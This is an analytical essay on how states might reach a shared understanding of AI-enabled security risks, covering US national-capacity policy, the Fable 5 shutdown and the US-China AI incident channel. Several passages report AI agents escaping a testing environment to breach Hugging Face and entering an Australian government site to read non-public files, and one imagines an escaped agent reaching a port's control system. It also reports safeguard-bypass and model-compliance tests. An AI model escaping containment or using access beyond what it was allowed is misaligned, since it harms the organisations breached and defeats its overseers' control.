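# Multilateral and bilateral responses to AI-enabled security threats: the case for a shared understanding of risk, and the obstacles to it

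## AI convergence and what a shared understanding of risk means

AI-enabled security threats are dangers that arise or grow when people use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, when states build it into their weapons and warning systems, or when an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend. They include computer break-ins, engineered disease and false alarms of nuclear attack. Many can begin in one country and do damage in another, so domestic law cannot settle who has to know about them and who has to act.

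On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Banks and ministries worldwide rely on the same few encryption methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. A day later Britain publicly agreed with the American view that the threat was significant but neither immediate nor widespread, as CNA reported in *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. A government that had not been briefed had only the public advice to move to newer encryption, and had to trust that the reason for it was sound.

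### What AI convergence is

AI convergence is the combination of AI with another technology or security field, such as biology, cyber operations or nuclear systems, so that each changes the risks of the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* explains the idea through "dual use", the capacity to serve both peaceful and harmful ends. AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology are all dual-use, and combining AI with either of the others can amplify the dangers of both. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, criticizes policymakers for usually studying one technology at a time, an approach that Eleonore Pauwels had already questioned in a 2019 report on converging risks. Some writers use the term more broadly. The Marconi Society's *Emerging AI and Convergence Risks*, for instance, applies it to AI combined with quantum computing and robotics.

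Someone with no laboratory experience who wanted to spread a dangerous germ once needed long study or a trained accomplice just to learn what to look for. A chatbot can now shorten that study, but it cannot do the laboratory work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) still describes hands-on skill and access to materials as serious barriers.

The cyber risk is easier to picture. A gang that used to send the same clumsy email to ten thousand hospital workers can now have an AI model tailor one to each of them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, partly blamed AI for a rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026, with more in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*.

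In 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely indicated an American nuclear missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded the alarm. No AI was involved. If an AI system raised such an alarm after weighing thousands of sensor readings in a way that nobody in the room could trace, an officer in Petrov's position would have less information for deciding whether to believe it, and perhaps less time.

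The Future of Life Institute sorts such risks into two types, convergence by technology and convergence by security environment, but defines neither. On the most natural reading, convergence by technology occurs when two tools, such as a language model and the methods of modern biology, together give a malicious person a capability that neither gives alone. Convergence by security environment would then occur when AI affects a single setting, such as a nuclear standoff, in several ways at once. The institute's nuclear examples fit this second reading well. During the same crisis, AI might be part of the command system, help one side find the other's hidden missiles, assist hackers in attacking the arsenal, and flood the public with fake news of an attack. The two types require different expertise. Biologists and AI developers can explain much about the first, but the second also depends on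 how rival militaries would interpret each other's moves.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To judge how serious any of this is, national security analysts often split risk into parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing book from a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, applies the scheme to AI. The Federation is a US think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, and its longer companion report, *Converging Risks*, writes the scheme as a formula:

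Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means who might act and why. The longer report breaks it down further into intent multiplied by capability. Vulnerability means the places where systems can fail or someone can misuse or manipulate them, and it covers weak institutions as well as weak software. Consequence means how large the harm is, how long it lasts and how far it spreads.

Because the factors are multiplied, the risk falls close to zero if any one of them does, even if the others stay the same. The Federation gives the example of polio, a virus that still exists but has few people left to infect because of vaccination.

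The briefing book gives a cyber example. Criminals and hostile states had the intent to break into networks before AI arrived. AI tools speed up the stages of an attack, from scouting the target to writing the code that exploits a flaw, so capability rises while intent stays the same. The vulnerability lies in complicated digital systems and in employees whom a well-written message can fool. The consequence can grow when a limited break-in spreads through connected systems. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya, which did not use AI, spread far beyond its original target and caused damage that the Federation puts at more than $10 billion.

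The Federation rightly warns against feeding numbers into this formula and trusting the answer. Attackers adapt to defences, so a repair in one place can move the threat to another. With AI, the categories can also overlap, because a badly supervised AI system is a vulnerability that may become the attacker. This has already happened on a small scale. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their testing environment and breached his company's systems, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

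Convergence makes every term harder for a single government to estimate. Officials assessing the threat from a hostile group abroad now need to know which AI models the group can reach, and private companies, many of them foreign, make most of those models. Modified versions of a model can also matter more than the official one. The campaign organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models in 2026 with requests for help with terrorism, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals, but two open models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A government that had tested only the originals would have badly underestimated the help a terrorist could get.

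Governments have a better view of their own weak points. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that around 70% of British internet traffic is already protected against attack by quantum computers, and that the internal networks of large organisations are the hard cases. But some of a country's weak points are in things its government neither owns nor inspects. *Converging Risks* lists cloud services, undersea cables, commercial satellite data and software components of mixed origin. A flaw in any of these is a domestic vulnerability, even though it is located abroad.

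Consequence may be the hardest of the three for a government to estimate alone, at least in the nuclear case, because it depends on what others believe. If a warning system in one country malfunctions and its forces change their posture, a rival may take the change for a deliberate signal. The severity of the outcome then depends on the rival's interpretation, which the first government cannot see. Governments also have little history to draw on. The Federation of American Scientists finds few cases, if any, of AI-supported decisions in or near a nuclear crisis.

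Even specialists have trouble anticipating how technologies will converge. For *Securing converged technologies*, a study published by the British government, Dwyer and Brough asked experts, in 16 interviews and a workshop, to identify future convergences affecting cyber security. The experts struggled, and often relied on existing strategy documents and technologies they already knew. Errors also compound, so an analyst who may be wrong by a factor of three on each of the three terms may be wrong by a factor of 27 on their product.

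A shared understanding of risk is agreement among states, based on common evidence, about which threats exist, how likely and serious they are, and what counts as a warning sign. It does not require agreement on what to do. Britain and the United States had such an understanding over encryption in December 2026, including on how urgent the matter was. A shared understanding does require more than a common worry. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that almost no government disputes the danger of AI helping a terrorist design a pathogen, but adds that "shared anxiety is not a policy". Two governments can both fear such a pathogen and still disagree about which AI models make one more likely.

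### Four kinds of information

States cannot reach this sort of agreement without sharing some information, and the kinds of information they might share differ greatly in who holds them and in what harm disclosure could do. *Converging Risks* urges the United States to share risk indicators, evaluation results, patterns of incidents and crisis warnings with other governments, partly through classified channels and partly in the open. A slightly different division is more useful for judging what states can realistically exchange.

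| Kind of information | Who usually holds it | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|
| General scientific assessments | Scientists, often in international groups | Low; most are public |
| Evaluation results | AI companies, some government and independent testers | Low for summary scores, high for the details of dangerous tests |
| Incident warnings | The companies and victims involved, then regulators and cyber agencies | High until defenders have fixed the problem, lower afterwards |
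| Intelligence about particular actors | Intelligence agencies | Very high, because it can expose how they obtained it |

A general scientific assessment summarizes what researchers know about AI's abilities and dangers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is close to this. It grew out of an international meeting in May 2026 and sets out the research problems that most need work. Such documents are easy to share because they reveal no secrets, but they are general. An official can learn from one that autonomous AI agents are becoming more capable, but not which product is an immediate concern.

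An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, including its dangerous abilities, so its results come much closer to answering the official's question. But these results can be hard to obtain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 roundtable said AI companies share information with the US government voluntarily, irregularly and on unequal terms. The experts also worried that the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too few staff to fill the gap. Sharing the results can also be dangerous, because a test that shows a model giving good advice on bomb-making contains that advice. Specialists call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Tech Against Terrorism dealt with it by issuing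 a redacted report, which replaced the names of compounds and procedural steps with general descriptions but left the pattern of results visible.

Incident warnings concern events in which an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm, though states have no agreed definition of an AI incident. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an agent developed by OpenAI had entered an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. The developer and the victim were in different countries, and no common rule specified what either should report, or to whom. At the Security Council that same day, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's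 chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could pass on new threats. Speed matters more than completeness in incident warnings. A warning can also be useful without the technical details, as in the encryption episode, when the NSA told everyone to change their systems while the details stayed secret.

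Intelligence about particular actors, by contrast, identifies who is responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in its review of the year to August 2025 that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to scout targets and evade detection, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. Agencies from 13 nations had also jointly accused three Chinese technology companies of a global hacking campaign. Governments publish conclusions like these when it suits them. The supporting evidence is harder to share because it may reveal the people and techniques an agency uses to obtain secrets. Sharing it with every state is also awkward because the evidence is about some of them.

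### Four forms of response

The number of countries that know about a threat can differ from the number that act on it. Unilateral action involves one state, bilateral cooperation two, and multilateral cooperation three or more under common arrangements. Multilateral cooperation can be small-group or universal. Small-group cooperation, which scholars call minilateral, involves a few willing or allied states, like the 13 whose agencies issued the joint accusation. Universal cooperation is open to every state, usually through the United Nations. Few people who favour one of these approaches reject all the others. They mostly disagree about where to begin and which approach deserves the most effort.

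The unilateral position is that each state should first build its own ability to test AI systems, protect its networks and handle emergencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued for this at the Security Council in September 2026, urging the Council to share good practice for building domestic capacity and not to pursue global regulation.

Supporters of a bilateral start want the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI development, to reach an understanding before anyone attempts a wider agreement. They hold that a shared sense of danger may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues.

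Advocates of small groups want willing states to agree on common tests and warnings without waiting for the United States and China to settle their differences. They start from a view similar to that of Chatham House, a London policy institute, which holds that global talks have stalled and that enforceable agreements are politically out of reach for both powers at present.

Under the universal position, every state has a place in common institutions because AI-enabled harm can start in or affect any country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called national action essential and global coordination "also indispensable", as Arab News reported in *UN chief calls for global coordination on AI risks*.

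## The case for building national capacity first

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, and said the US government would watch it through the Department of Justice, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. He granted that AI brings challenges, as every major technology does, but mocked people who warn of catastrophe.

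Michael Kratsios made the more careful argument at the Security Council the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told its members, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. He did not object to talks between governments unless they "drift towards global governance", as quoted in Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He argued that each country should legislate for its own people and that international bodies should help by sharing good practice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported his examples of what a government can do at home, which were American work with AI companies on testing new models, clearinghouses for repairing software flaws, and guidance on which existing criminal laws apply. "Domestic capacity" here means people and institutions that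 can test a model, fix weak systems and prosecute misuse.

Other leaders were also suspicious of heavy regulation. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refusing to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, warned that state control over AI lets a government limit what others create. His objection applies to national regulators too, so it fits awkwardly with Kratsios's position.

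Russia's position sounds similar, but it protects sovereignty and has little to do with building capacity. Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council that states should decide nationally how humans keep control of AI, and that dialogue must be consensual, inclusive and between governments (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). In July, however, deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov welcomed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place where every state gets a hearing (Mail.ru, *В МИД призвали не позволить ИИ создать новые формы неравенства и зависимости*). In November a General Assembly committee adopted Russia's own AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, over Western opposition. The text leaves out military uses (Kommersant, *Зампостпреда при ООН*). A month earlier, Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, had said he saw no convincing grounds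 for extra restrictions on military AI (Mosregtoday, *Небензя*). If dialogue requires consensus, Russia can take part without having to accept any control it did not choose.

### Four arguments for national primacy

Kratsios's appeal to "the American people's representatives" is an argument about accountability. Voters who dislike a national AI law can remove the politicians who passed it, but they cannot vote out an international regulator. However, the people an AI system harms may have no vote in the country that built it. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, Australians could not hold American officials to account. Accountability can also be weak at home. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the Trump administration's main AI security order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

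A single government can also move faster than a large group. The Security Council first met on AI's risks in 2023, and the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI only in 2025. The US Commerce Department restricted two AI models in June 2026 about a day after hearing of a problem with them. This speed is a strong reason for governments to keep their own emergency powers for threats such as newly discovered software flaws, where every day of delay helps attackers. It is a weaker reason to avoid agreements, because states can settle in advance how they will use those powers. Domestic politics causes delays too. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

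Trump cares most about the technological lead. He told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A supporter could argue on security grounds that if American companies obeyed a global rule and Chinese companies quietly ignored it, the best models would end up in a country that Washington cannot influence. That worry is reasonable as long as nobody can check compliance. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, saw the American position as an attempt to preserve superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Whatever the motive, the security argument only works for a country that has a lead to protect, and Nigeria has none.

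Of the four arguments, advocates of global rules could learn most from the one about adopting bad rules too early. At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios argued that policy built around "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy (Daily Tribune, 2026). He also thought safety could become a pretext for tyranny. International rules are hard to amend because many governments have to agree again, and a rule written for this year's models may not suit the next generation well. If countries regulate separately, one country's mistake does less damage and the rest can learn from it.

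How much this matters depends on what is being proposed. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures just before Trump spoke, so the position he opposed had real support. But the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, takes a milder position. In an interview with Balasyan (2026), *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»*, he said that most of the necessary law already exists, in areas such as humanitarian law and human rights, and that the task is to connect it to AI. The UN's scientific panel does not regulate anyone either. If governments do not understand AI well enough to govern it, they have reason to hold off on detailed global rules and to study the risks together.

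### The policy in practice

Trump signed the order that Heath criticizes, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That limited release may come well before the public one.

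The same order set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence. Kratsios later recommended a similar approach to other countries. The order is narrower than the problem of AI convergence, though, because its tests cover cyber abilities but not biology or nuclear systems.

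Ten days later the administration took a much blunter measure. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

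Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that other models already on the market could do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with the second point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed in private talks to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organizations. It is still unclear whether the law allowed any of this, because the government relied on export controls, and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

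The episode supports the argument from speed, because officials acted within a day, but it weakens the argument from accountability, because the public never saw the evidence or the standard they applied. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with a path towards recognizing allies' reviews. The Atlantic Council article proposes published criteria, a written finding of harm before any shutdown, and emergency orders that expire after thirty days. Neither concludes that an international body should take over, and a country could adopt all of these proposals and still put national capacity first.

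The administration has become less open. By the end of June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the voluntary arrangement had become a licensing system in all but name. The framework was due on 1 August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published it in mid-October. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The White House did launch a task force in early October, the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes identifying new AI security threats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

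### What other governments can learn

An official in another country can read the executive order, test any publicly available model and install software patches from the American clearinghouse. These are useful, but the official cannot see the NSA's tests, the score at which a model becomes "covered", or how any particular model did. The order allows the NSA's assessments to be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. According to Conner, it is unclear whether the framework stops American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign testing institute could no longer make up for this by asking the companies for access to their models. The US government may also lack information, because companies have no general federal duty to report what they find.

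A Brazilian ministry whose security team was using Fable 5 to check its software on 12 June would have lost access to the model by that night, knowing only that Washington was worried about something. It could not have told whether the cause was a serious new danger or a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. The ministry therefore would not have known whether it needed to check its defences.

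Close allies are better placed. Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the United States the same week in September, and in December it was able to endorse the American assessment of the encryption threat within a day. The published order does not give other countries that kind of access, so they have to rely on their relationship with Washington.

### What national defences can and cannot do

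A great advantage of national defences is that they work wherever the threat comes from. If a hospital repairs a flaw in its software, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whatever their country or AI model. If a company that makes DNA to order refuses to produce a dangerous sequence, it does not matter who designed it. Neither measure requires a rival's consent or a way to check its promises. In terms of the risk formula, these measures lower vulnerability and sometimes consequence, but they do very little to reduce the threat itself.

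*Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, published in the newsletter Nonzero, makes this point against an earlier UN speech by Kratsios. It asks how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a weapon made abroad with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. The criticism is a little unfair, because good hospitals and well-maintained networks would reduce the damage. But they would not provide advance warning, and a government cannot inspect a foreign laboratory or AI company on its own authority.

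The June shutdown worked because Anthropic is an American company and ran its models as a service it could switch off. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have recalled a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers lose control of such a model once they publish it, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls then help only at certain chokepoints. Most governments are in an even weaker position because they have no leading AI company under their jurisdiction.

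American officials advise other governments against trying to build their own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026), the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, calls the idea that every nation should build its own computers, data and models the surest way to stay a generation behind. Michael Kratsios has called full self-containment unrealistic for any country, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In India, he offered American technology instead. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) promises that American companies will build the infrastructure and the partner country will own it.

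This is probably sound economics, since few countries could afford to compete at the frontier. But it means that for most states, "domestic capacity" comes down to being good at using and checking technology from abroad. Access to a model running on American servers can end quickly, as events in June showed. Data centres on a country's own soil and open models it has already downloaded are safer in this respect.

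### How far exchanging good practice reaches

Kratsios could fairly reply that he never proposed isolation. Sharing good practice is a form of cooperation, and for a country with few specialists it may be more useful than a seat at a treaty conference. A testing team in Kenya that learns how to probe a model for dangerous abilities no longer has to rely on an American or Chinese company's account of what the model can do. National agencies would also have to carry out most of any international agreement, so the national position is right that countries need these skills under either approach.

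Good practice shows people how to look, but includes little of what others have already found. It covers general science and some evaluation methods, but not the results for a particular model, warnings about an incident in progress or intelligence about a hostile group. A good manual could have taught Australian officials how to search their website's records for an intruder, but it could not have alerted them to one in June. The United States has also limited what it can teach by classifying the tests at the centre of its own system.

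The administration seems to accept in practice that some dangers call for more than building national capacity. Hendrix reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents in the same week Kratsios spoke.

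## The case for starting with the United States and China

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 closely resembles a proposal in *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026) by Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The essay opens a collection by American and Chinese experts who meet for unofficial talks on AI and national security, which Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The collection covers the misuse of AI by non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist networks.

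Chan argues for starting with the United States and China because their companies develop and run the vast majority of the most capable AI models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. If both governments made their companies block the same dangerous requests, the rule would cover most of the AI an attacker might want to use, which no other pair of governments could achieve.

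Cooperation would serve the interests of both the United States and China, because a gang that shuts down a power company or a terrorist who releases a pathogen could hurt either country. AI tools are also cheap. Chan points out that, for a few hundred dollars, anyone can use a model that performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What the two governments could agree on

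Chan wants common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on how much the models help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Without common guidelines, a user blocked by an American model can try a Chinese one, which is known as security arbitrage. The guidelines would work best for models that companies run on their own servers and would be less effective for open-weight models.

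The essay also recommends exchanging information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including what they attempted, examples of their prompts and the answers they got, and possibly their identities. Suppose a group puts half of its questions about a toxin to an American model and the other half to a Chinese one. Each company might mistake the group for a curious student, but someone with both sets of records would recognize a plan. Sharing this information is the most demanding of Chan's proposals because it involves intelligence about particular actors. Chan notes that the two countries have shared law enforcement information before, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but only to a limited degree.

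An emergency line would require much less of the two countries. Chan imagines a group that attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from the other. The line would let the accused government explain what it knows before anyone retaliates. Between emergencies, officials could use it to discuss new risks, so they would already know each other when something went wrong.

In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian mostly agrees but sets three conditions for making cooperation feasible. It should address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking of banks and hospitals, leave political values aside, and proceed in small, separate steps. For example, the two governments might adopt similar safeguards in parallel while their regulators hold limited technical exchanges. Separate steps seem wise between rivals because a dispute over one need not stop the others.

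Qi's third condition is that safety measures be compatible with economic development, both in the two countries and in poorer ones. This condition could prove the hardest to meet. Qi warns against frameworks that focus on restriction and widen technology gaps, and a Chinese negotiator could easily cite that warning to oppose American export controls on chips.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, has more basic doubts. Inspectors can count missile silos, but O'Hanlon observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make arms control easier. States have had a treaty against biological weapons for half a century and still have no agreed system for verifying it. O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals, along with screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA, but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers are using new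 technologies against each other. O'Hanlon ends the reply by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence, which follows from the view that technical safeguards need a political relationship to support them.

The lack of physical footprints makes some of Chan's ideas harder to verify than others. Neither government could easily tell whether the other was hiding a dangerous model or withholding what it knew about a terrorist group. But testers in either country can check remotely whether the other's public chatbots refuse to help with a nerve agent. An emergency line needs no inspectors, since each side can tell whether the other answers when it calls.

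### The official record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first formal talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. The delegations were also poorly matched. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included AI safety specialists. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

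Six months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to this. This commitment is the clearest understanding on AI that the two countries have reached, but it is narrow. A human can make the final decision while relying on an AI system's report that missiles are coming, so the commitment does not address false alarms like the one Petrov faced in 1983.

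Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, writes that the meeting produced an explicit call for more cooperation on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) emphasized trade, starting with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors. Formal talks on AI risks did not resume for the rest of the year.

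At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue between governments. The Chinese foreign ministry announced it on 19 May, before the White House had formally done so. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but he also wanted "some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is Chan's subject. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

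The two governments also meant different things by "strategic stability", though both described the summit as a step towards it. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

The talks finally began on 20 September at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reported that he also wanted a common view of shared goals and threats. Such a view would be close to a shared understanding of risk. Reuters reported that the two sides did not discuss American controls on advanced chips. China's commerce ministry counts this round, which ran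 until 23 September, as the first session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day China published an almost identical text that used "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference hardly matters in practice, but it shows how carefully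 each government guards its own language. The two governments still have to agree on what "incident" means.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xinhua's account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), describes a much vaguer commitment, with Xi calling on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks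 and keep the technology under human control.

Bessent did not explain what makes a military action "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. A commander who approves a target every few seconds is "involved" but may have little control. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one but weaker, because it rests on one official's description in a television interview.

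The second session of the dialogue was due in November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two sides had set it for the 27th, and on the 24th a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described it as upcoming. No report of the session seems to have appeared by early December, though the officials may have met privately. There also seems to have been no report by then of either government using the incident channel, so there is no public evidence yet that it works.

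Military talks offer a partial comparison. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss the subject. But progress on the memorandum has been slow, partly because of disagreements among American officials, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

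### What an incident channel needs

Suppose that at two in the morning an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and gets into the control system of a Chinese port. The company has to notice and tell the US government. An official then has to decide whether this is the kind of event the two countries agreed to report, and whether it is serious enough. The official has to know whom to call in Beijing and call before Chinese investigators conclude that they are under attack. Someone in Beijing then has to reply with what they can see and what they intend to do.

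The public texts of September leave nearly all of this open.

| What the channel needs | Question it settles | What the public texts supply |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | What is an AI incident? | None, only the phrase "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| A threshold | How serious must it be? | None, though Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and threats to national security |
| A named office | Who calls, and who picks up? | None; Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither side has named an office for the channel |
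| A deadline | How soon must the warning come? | None, though Bessent wants warnings to be prompt |
| A duty to answer | What must the recipient do? | None |

The White House text also gives no starting date and does not list the information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private. The missing definition is more worrying than the missing office, because a confidential telephone number would work as well as a published one.

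Chinese officials seem to know what is missing. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and described the officials' plans for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article lists agreeing on what counts as a major risk, then on which events to report, how quickly and with what information. It also raises what should happen if one side fails to report. This agenda covers most of the table, so it matters a good deal whether the November session took place.

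Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States has no general rule of this kind, so in the port example, American officials might first learn of the escape from Beijing. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes.

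Experts differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A high threshold would spare both governments many embarrassing calls, but it would also leave the people at each end without practice, and they might speak for the first time during a crisis.

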